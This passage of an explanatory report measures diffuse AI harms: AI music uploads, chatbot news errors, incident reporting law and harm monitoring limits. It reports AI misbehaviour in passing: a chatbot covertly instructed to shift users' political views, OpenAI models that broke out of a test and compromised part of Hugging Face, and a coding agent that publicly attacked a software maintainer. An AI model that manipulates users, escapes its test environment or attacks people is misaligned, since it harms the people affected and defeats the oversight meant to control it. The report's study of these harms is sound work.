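| Listener | AI tracks as a share of genuine plays | 0.3% |
| Musician | AI tracks as a share of plays that earn royalties | 0.3% to 2% |
| Moderator | Tracks to check on a peak day | Up to 180,000 |

A listener who plays 1,000 tracks a month would hear about three made by AI. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to plays, so a musician would lose about 2 per cent of royalties if the service paid for every AI stream, and 0.3 per cent if it paid for none of the fraudulent ones. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as manipulated. The loss could be much larger for someone who records background music for sleep or study, if AI tracks are concentrated in those categories. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each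 of 180,000 daily uploads would need 1,500 hours a day, so Deezer has to use software. If that software wrongly flagged one human track in 1,000, about 90 musicians a day would have reason to complain.

The gap between uploads and plays is partly an artefact, because uploads are new while people choose what to play from decades of recordings. Even a very popular new genre would start with a small share of streams. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the 1 to 3 per cent is a poor guide to services that don't. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the detector could recognise songs only from certain tools, so both counts probably miss some AI tracks.

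The trend is more informative. AI uploads rose from 10,000 to about 75,000 a day in just over a year, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), and kept rising until October. AI music's published share of streams was 1 to 3 per cent in both April and October. Listening didn't grow in step with supply, although the share could have tripled within that range.

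News has a similar gap between what is produced and what is seen. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that AI had written all or part of about 9 per cent of new articles, usually without disclosure. Small local papers used AI disproportionately. Weighting by readership would probably bring the national figure below 9 per cent, but readers in a town with a single small newspaper could be seeing a much higher share.

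### Asking people what they have seen

Few companies publish figures like Deezer's, so researchers mostly rely on surveys. In the nine-country survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), 38 per cent had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent a year earlier, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. The share who use chatbots for news is much lower, at 10 per cent in a separate Reuters Institute report, while an Ofcom survey found that one in five Britons use AI to access news. The results depend on whether a survey asks about "information" or "news", and about "AI" or "chatbots".

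Self-reports are reasonable evidence about things people do deliberately, such as opening a chatbot. They are much worse for things people encounter by accident. In Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 74 per cent of 6,672 music streamers thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October and found at least one such track in nearly 57 per cent. If the two groups were alike, at least

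74 + 57 − 100 = 31 per cent

of people were wrong about their own playlists.

People who switch services may differ from other listeners, since they could have larger or more adventurous collections. Having at least one AI track is also a low bar. If only one track in about 600 were AI-made, chance alone would put at least one in 57 per cent of 500-track libraries. Small detector errors would also inflate the result. If the detector wrongly flagged one human track in 1,000, about 39 per cent of 500-track libraries would contain a false alarm. The check is therefore good evidence that many people are unaware of AI music in their collections, but poor evidence that they hear much of it.

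Listeners can't easily correct their own reports. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97 per cent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. Someone labelling all three at random would succeed one time in eight, so the 3 per cent success rate is worse than chance, perhaps because people assumed that anything pleasant was human or because the test counted "don't know" as a failure.

Survey measures of exposure to AI material also depend on how much of it is labelled. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 24 per cent of people in the nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying that AI had made something. If a new law doubled the number of labels, this figure would rise even if the amount of AI material stayed the same. A reader who sees only unlabelled AI material may truthfully report seeing no labels.

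### How often assistants get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international audits of how AI assistants answer news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other public media organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 common news questions to the free versions of four assistants in 14 languages. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and unsupported editorial comment.

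| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant accuracy problems, the kind most likely to mislead a reader, affected 20 per cent of answers. Gemini's sourcing problems contributed a lot to the headline figure of 45 per cent, and the other three assistants averaged about 34 per cent. The figure also depends on which questions are asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants would have scored better in an audit with more questions like the one about the World Cup.

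The questions also asked assistants to use the participating broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people don't ask for. The graders knew that material well, but they worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. These interests are a reason to read the graders' examples, but not to ignore the result. Among the BBC answers, which can be compared with an earlier round, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

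The EBU apparently hasn't repeated the full audit. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The nearest thing to an update is a study by Suzgun and colleagues, who gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four chatbots got more than 90 per cent right. When the researchers removed the answer options on a test day in April, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 per cent. It fell to between 19 and 70 per cent on questions containing a subtle false premise, of the kind a reader might introduce by misremembering a story.

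These scores aren't comparable with the EBU's, because picking the right option is easier than writing a well-sourced answer. Newer models have also replaced most of those in both studies, though the pattern of errors may last longer than the rates. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, at 79 per cent on average against 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. Hindi speakers therefore got about twice as many wrong answers, but Hindi made up only a sixth of the questions, so it lowered the overall score by less than 2 points. The chatbots wrote Hindi fluently. Their main weakness was finding sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

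*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found a smaller version of the same problem. The chatbots were accurate on many of its 22 questions, but several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a rule is different only in Scotland, an answer that gives the rule for the rest of the UK is right for about 92 per cent of the population but wrong for everyone in Scotland.

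### From wrong answers to harmed readers

An error rate per answer is the start of a chain. The harm to a reader over a year is roughly

answers read × share wrong × share of errors believed × share acted on × cost of acting

Suppose someone asks five news questions a week, or 260 a year, and 20 per cent of the answers, or 52, have a serious error. If the person catches a quarter of the errors, 39 bad answers remain. If one in 50 of those affects a decision, and a bad decision costs an average of $10, the expected harm is about $8 a year. Under the same assumptions, someone who asks one question a month would lose less than 40 cents a year.

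Apart from the 20 per cent, all these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates for the later steps. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, which suggests that many errors go unnoticed. The $10 stands for an unpriced harm, which valuation methods handle badly, since a wrong belief about a war or a minister may never cost the reader anything but still affect a vote.

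The calculation also gives gross harm. If the same reader would otherwise have used a search engine and picked up a serious error 15 per cent of the time, the assistant is responsible only for the extra 5 percentage points, and the annual harm is about $2. The assistant may even do better than a search engine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims.

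A reader who gets a correct fact with the wrong link from an AI summary may lose nothing, but the error can damage trust in a newsroom that didn't make it. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42 per cent of UK adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The last quantity is the effect on belief. Most experiments measure it by paying people to talk politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, which guarantees exposure. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when the chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

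The researchers built their own assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant. Another got a version with hidden instructions to argue, whenever it could do so naturally, against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

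| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95 per cent range for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, a third of its users had seen the message, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to everybody's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never saw it. The estimated effect on those who did was small, at 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A median of 54 words about UBI in a chat about something else evidently persuades less than 212 words in a conversation devoted to it.

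The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later, so the 21 points would probably shrink too.

### What one point would mean

Suppose a state has 5 million voters and a million of them use a chatbot that covertly favours one side. If it persuades 1 per cent of them to switch sides, those 10,000 people shift the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by fewer than 12,000 votes. Nobody in the state could identify a vote that the chatbot had changed, and a poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect the shift.

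But the experiment can't establish that this would happen. Applied to the same million users, its 95 per cent range runs from 16,000 people moving the wrong way to 37,000 moving the right way. Measuring a true effect of 1 point reliably would take about 37,000 participants instead of the 2,566 who completed the final survey. (The effect on the full attitude scale is more precise, but the bottom of its 95 per cent range is almost exactly zero, and it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.)

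The effect might be smaller in a real election. Few people have fixed opinions on UBI, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, whereas a company promoting a candidate would waste much of its effort on people who already agreed. But the effect might also be larger, because a company could train the model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it, keep going for years, and influence people who never use the chatbot but talk to those who do. A comparison between individuals would miss that last effect because it would reach the control group too.

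Open persuasion could matter as much as the covert kind. If one voter in 20 had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the average shift would be about 1 point, the same as covert persuasion of everybody. Rose's prevention paradox applies here, although the few strongly affected people would be easier to find. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for a change. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it.

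### Small languages and unpaid maintainers

The average effect on readers or voters can be tiny while a few people do a great deal of extra work. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who took over running the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of its about 1,500 articles, often with machine translation. He deleted most of them and later asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the edition, and the committee agreed. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of those editions' articles were uncorrected machine translations.

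Wikipedia has more than 60 million articles in all languages, so 1,500 bad ones are about 0.0025 per cent of the total. In Greenlandic, which has about 57,000 speakers, they may be most of the encyclopaedia. A Greenlandic speaker who complains that AI has ruined online reference material and a researcher who finds no change in Wikipedia's average quality can therefore both be right. Bad articles can also lead to more bad articles, because Wikipedia is one of the main sources of online text in many small languages and companies train translation models on it.

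Software maintainers have a similar problem with bug reports. The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year were AI-written junk, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports had described a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for anything from half an hour to three hours. At roughly 100 reports a year, 20 worthless ones that each take an hour from 3.5 people cost

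20 × 3.5 × 1 = 70 hours

The 70 hours spent reading plausible but worthless security reports average ten hours for each of the seven people who share the work, on top of the time they spend on reports that deserve attention. Averaged over all of curl's users, the same total is far less than a second each. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit worthless ones.

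The net effect of AI-assisted bug reports is harder to judge than the burden they place on maintainers. Stenberg has also praised people who used AI tools to find real bugs in curl. Better models should lead to fewer false reports, but they could also lead to many more genuine ones, which take longer to handle. The figure to collect is the time maintainers spend on reports, which only they can record.

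### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Those who doubt that generative AI has made misinformation more harmful argue that few people go looking for it. Lies were plentiful and easy to produce long before generative AI, but their effect was limited because most people avoid politics when they have a choice, and those who seek it out tend to have firm views already. In the last week of September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent were requests for a voting recommendation. On this view, producing more material does not make more people look for it. AI may even help, since conversations with it reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, and none of the chatbots in Full Fact's test repeated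 the false claims behind its most sensitive questions.

People who worry about these harms can accept nearly all of that. Their best argument is that people increasingly get everything they read through a few companies' products. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A subtler change would be harder to notice and would reach millions of people at once. Outsiders can also try to influence the answers. A test by Reporters Without Borders, covered in Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Chatbots können Sanktionen russischer Medien umgehen* (2026), found that chatbots would supply material from Russian state media banned in the European Union when asked for it. Chatbot use is growing quickly, so political conversations may not stay as rare as they were in 2026. An experiment cited by Suzgun and colleagues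 found that techniques that make a chatbot more persuasive also tend to make it less accurate.

The two sides disagree partly about what to measure. The sceptics mostly cite exposure and effects on belief, which are small so far, while their opponents cite output, error rates and what a chatbot can do once a conversation has begun, which are large. The main factual question is how many people will talk to chatbots about politics, and how often the chatbots will bring it up. No experiment can establish whether companies will be more restrained than the experiment's instructions were.

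The sceptics have the better evidence on whether the large volume of AI-made material is changing many votes now. They have much less evidence on slow changes that affect everybody. Trust in news has fallen to 37 per cent, the lowest since 2015, but it could have fallen for many reasons, and there is no group of countries without AI for comparison. A small effect on voters also doesn't show that the harm to people who maintain curl or read Greenlandic is small, because that harm doesn't depend on anyone being persuaded.

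## Writing the methods into impact assessments and incident reporting

Companies hold many of the figures missing from the estimates above, such as how often a chatbot fails someone in distress or how many junior vacancies a firm has dropped. Two kinds of rule could make them share those figures. Incident-reporting laws require a company to tell a regulator when something has gone wrong, and impact-assessment rules require an organisation to describe a system's likely harms before using it. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with identifiable events in mind, so they cover few diffuse harms.

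### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

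Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but in July EU legislators postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hardly any company will have to file an Article 73 report before those dates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on these reports when the amendment passed.

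The delay didn't affect the largest general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes, and their developers must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and where the EU was affected. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July incident in which its models broke out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

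Two American states have narrower laws:

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Mainly catastrophic harm, or injury after a theft of the model or a loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
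| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The OECD's voluntary common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items for governments to record about an incident, seven of them compulsory for anyone who adopts it. Recording the same items would make it easier to match cases across databases, which capture-recapture requires, but each report would still describe one incident.

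None of these rules would cover the $30 charge in the toy state or the graduate's missing vacancies. The closest is the AI Act's two-day reporting deadline for widespread infringements, which covers harm to many people at once. It applies only if somebody has broken EU law, and raising a bill or not advertising a job is usually legal.

The test for cause is another obstacle to reporting. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose AI caused 25 of 75 serious illnesses, but no one could tell which 25. A provider that took "reasonable likelihood" to mean "more likely than not" would report none of them, because each illness would have only a one-in-three chance of having been caused by AI.

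### Ten incidents and eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rules like these detect the incidents they should. Its eight criteria come from existing AI laws and from reporting systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation. Assessors first discard cases that AI didn't cause or that fall outside the rules. Some events, such as the theft of a model, trigger escalation immediately. For the rest, assessors group related cases and then consider severity, spread across borders, irreversibility and near misses. An "escalate" result means countries need to coordinate a response, and an "alert" means they should share information.

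| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

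The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The deepfakes and the psychological harm met the criteria only because assessors could group related cases.

Even those two results are shaky. To be escalated, a group of cases has to reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale, but the paper reports that neither group reached that level in any category of harm when assessors followed the scale's written descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding categories together, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement. The assessors also chose the ten incidents themselves, so the results can't be read as a detection rate.

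Gomez and colleagues trace the missed harms to four features of current laws:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may know that thieves have copied its model but can't see what they do with it. By contrast, countries must tell the World Health Organization about a single case of smallpox.
- Assessors consider incidents one by one. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together might rate 4 or 5.
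- Some thresholds are impossible to apply and others are very high. Developers have no agreed measure of "serious harm" to health, while SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The laws assume that harm comes in events. A standing condition, meaning a continuing low-level harm across a large population, has no clear start or end to report.

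Ordinary triggers for incident reporting fail when a harm is ongoing. Psychological harm from chatbots is always present in many countries, so a trigger based on spread across borders would either never go off or be on permanently, in which case officials would learn to ignore it.

The paper's main example of a standing condition is the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users, or 0.07 per cent, whom it describes as having risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The example is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's 0.07 per cent covered only psychosis and mania, and it counted users who showed signs of illness, whether or not the chatbot had harmed them.

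### Adding related incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to combine related IT incidents with the same root cause and judge them together. An incident can count as major if, for example, it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours.

Suppose 50 employers use the same hiring software, and a faulty update wrongly rejects 2,500 qualified applicants at each. No employer comes near a limit of 100,000 people, but the total is 125,000. Since an employer can't see what happened at the other 49, the duty to add up the cases has to fall on the software company or a regulator. The 2026 amendment helps a little, because companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office instead of separate national authorities.

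Grouping can't help with harms that leave no individual cases to add up, such as junior jobs that a firm never advertises.

### Tolerance limits

A tolerance limit is a level of harm, or a change in it, that triggers a review. Banks monitor fraud losses against a baseline, and the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose similar limits for standing conditions, under which a company would report abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

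Suppose a chatbot developer checks a random 500,000 conversations every week for cases in which the chatbot failed to direct a person in crisis to help. The baseline is 400 cases a week. If cases occur independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √400, or 20. The developer could set the limit two or three standard deviations above the baseline:

| Limit | False alarms expected in a year | Average wait to detect a lasting 10 per cent rise |
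|---|---|---|
| More than 440 cases | 1.2 | 2 weeks |
| More than 460 cases | 0.08, or one in about 12 years | 6 weeks |

Holidays, news stories and software updates would make real counts vary more than this. If the standard deviation were 30, the limit of 440 would give nearly five false alarms a year and the limit of 460 about one. The developer should therefore use at least a year of its own data to calculate the variation before choosing a limit.

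A limit on the total can miss a change in who is harmed. Suppose teenagers in one region account for 8 of the 400 cases, and cases in that group double. The total rises to 408, too small a change to notice. A separate limit of 17 for that group would detect the change in about three weeks, but a developer monitoring 50 groups of that size should expect about four false alarms a year. A limit on the total can also miss a change in severity, since the worst cases could double while the total stayed at 400.

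A slow rise is harder to catch. If the developer resets the baseline every quarter and harm grows by 2 per cent a quarter, the change may never exceed the limit, yet after five years harm will be 49 per cent higher. A limit on change therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well, like the Bank of England's. Someone also has to judge whether the original 400 cases a week were acceptable, because a statistical test cannot settle that.

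Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm first, then monitoring them continuously, and only then setting limits. Agreement on categories is still a long way off. OpenAI counts users with signs of particular illnesses, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. Both published one-off studies instead of continuous figures. Without shared categories, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

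The EU could introduce such limits through guidance that the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. The guidance must include a template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after launch. The template could ask for a baseline, a limit and the expected number of false alarms. It wouldn't cover most general chatbots, because they aren't high-risk systems.

### What impact assessments ask

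The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment comes closest to addressing effects on groups. From 2 December 2027, public bodies, private firms providing public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete one before first using a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. The assessment must also set out a plan for dealing with harm, including a way for people to complain.

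The organisation has to send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when the facts change. The European Commission is consulting on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) describes a related method for EU-funded researchers. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and doesn't average across rights, so a good result on privacy can't cancel a bad one on discrimination. But an assessor could still average across people, which is how the 20,000 households disappeared from the state's figures.

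Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire that federal departments complete before automating an administrative decision. It asks how the system could affect rights, health, economic interests and the environment, and whether those effects can be reversed. The score places the system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. If a department can show at least 80 per cent of the listed safeguards, the system's score is reduced by 15 per cent, even if the safeguards do little for the people most at risk.

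ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in 2025, provides guidance for any organisation on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. Organisations choose their own measures.

None of the three requires a denominator, a comparison group or a total across all the organisations using the same product. Suppose 30 lenders use one credit model that wrongly refuses one applicant in 200. Each lender could truthfully describe the risk as small, but all 30 would probably refuse the same person, and none of their assessments would reveal it. If the lenders used different models, another lender might accept that person.

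### A one-page form

The form below adds the missing items, using the toy state's data centre as the example. The state's utility regulator would fill it in with forecasts before approving the connection and with actual bills each year afterwards. The question follows the SORT template and states the counterfactual.

| Item | Entry | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Among households in the utility's territory, how many pay at least $5 a month more than they would without the data centre, per calendar year? | The regulator, which fixes the wording before seeing any bills |
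| Denominator | 20,000 households in the territory, shown beside the state's 1,000,000 | The utility's billing records |
| Unit of analysis | The utility's territory, because the charge applies there; repeat for the state | The utility's tariffs and service map |
| Source of complaints | Letters with a bill attached, counted once per household, plus calls to 400 random households that didn't write | The regulator and the state's consumer advocate |
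| Comparison group | Customers of similar utilities without a new data centre, whose bills rose in parallel for five years beforehand | The other utilities and the US Energy Information Administration |
| Effects outside the area | 980,000 households save $1 a month; recalculate the market price without the data centre's demand | The grid operator and its market monitor |
| Who bears the cost | The territory's households lose $600,000 a month and the rest gain $980,000; break down both by income | The utility for bills and the Census Bureau for incomes |
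| Confidence | High that the charge exists, medium that it is $30 more than without the data centre, low for market prices | The regulator, with reasons |
| Trigger for review | Average extra cost above $35 a month; more than 1 per cent of households elsewhere losing $5 a month; or the data centre using under 70 per cent of its contracted power | The utility's billing and meter records |

The unit-of-analysis row helps prevent the mistake made in Flint, where grouping data by ZIP code hid the lead. The 400 calls show whether the people who complain are typical, and the trigger takes into account both the size of the harm and where it falls.

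No single body could complete this form. The data centre's operator, which would normally write the impact assessment, has little data beyond its own power use. A chatbot's developer has the conversations and the user numbers, while hospitals and coroners know what happened to the person. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers, who see most of the early warning signs, have the least incentive to report them. Evidence about junior jobs is split between employers, job sites, payroll companies and national statistics offices.

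Other industries cope with scattered evidence by collecting reports through many channels. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States. For pesticides, reports come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments. For aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, one study estimated that 91 per cent reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems, with at least ten smaller systems adding to the main one. Reports of diffuse AI harms would be harder to collect, because people may not notice the harm, whereas a pilot usually knows that the plane has hit something.

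### Objections

Filling in the form takes time. If 50 employers each spent 40 hours assessing the same hiring software, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. If the software company spent 40 hours on a shared assessment and each employer spent 4 on local details, the total would fall to 240. Article 27 already allows an organisation to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. But employers might also copy the list of affected groups and overlook one that matters only in their town. A regulator could require each employer to write the local rows from scratch. It could also exempt systems that affect only a few hundred people, unless the possible harm is severe.

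Companies could also manipulate the figures. Suppose the weekly sample contains 500 harmful conversations and the developer's software finds 80 per cent of them, which gives the baseline of 400. If an update finds only 70 per cent, the count falls to 350 with no change in harm, and harmful conversations could then rise by 14 per cent before the count returned to 400. An update could also lower the detection rate by accident. Developers can guard against both problems by keeping a fixed set of conversations that people have graded, rerunning the software on it after every update, and letting an outside auditor draw the weekly sample.

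Penalties give companies more reason to manipulate their counts. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies accountable, because people won't volunteer information that could get them fined. A sensible compromise would be to penalise a company for hiding or altering its counts but not for exceeding a limit. Victims would then have to seek compensation through a separate process, which they may find too weak.

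Detailed local figures can expose individuals. If a county reports that a benefits system harmed 42 people, and the published figures for all but one town add up to 39, anyone can work out that the last town has 3. If that town is small, neighbours may guess who they are. Statistical agencies usually withhold small counts, but this hides the places where a harm may be concentrated. It would be better to give the regulator the full data and publish only whether each area has passed its limit, or to combine small areas that share the same exposure, such as villages served by one utility.

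Developers can fairly object to being held responsible for harms that no single developer causes. Suppose five chatbots each have a baseline of 400 cases a week and a limit of 460, and each rises to an average of 430. Each then has about a 7 per cent chance of passing its own limit in a given week. Their combined baseline is 2,000, with an equally strict limit of 2,134, and the new combined average of 2,150 would pass it in about 63 per cent of weeks. This is a good argument for requiring every developer to submit its counts in the same format. It doesn't settle who should pay for the harm, and a duty to report counts is much easier to defend than a duty to compensate people whom another company's product may have harmed.

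Pooled company data would still miss some harms. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, and that even perfect data from every developer would not have revealed it.

Finally, the comparison with disease has limits. A laboratory can confirm measles, but whether a chatbot's reply was harmful is partly a matter of judgement, and even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed. Unlike measles, higher electricity prices benefit some people. A company might also change its behaviour to stay below a reporting threshold, which a virus doesn't do. Denominators, case definitions and comparison groups remain useful because none of them depends on the harm being contagious or on everyone agreeing that it is bad. Baselines need more care, because one for a chatbot may be out of date after the next release, while one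 for measles can last for years. Developers would therefore have to run the old and new versions on the same sample before moving the limit.
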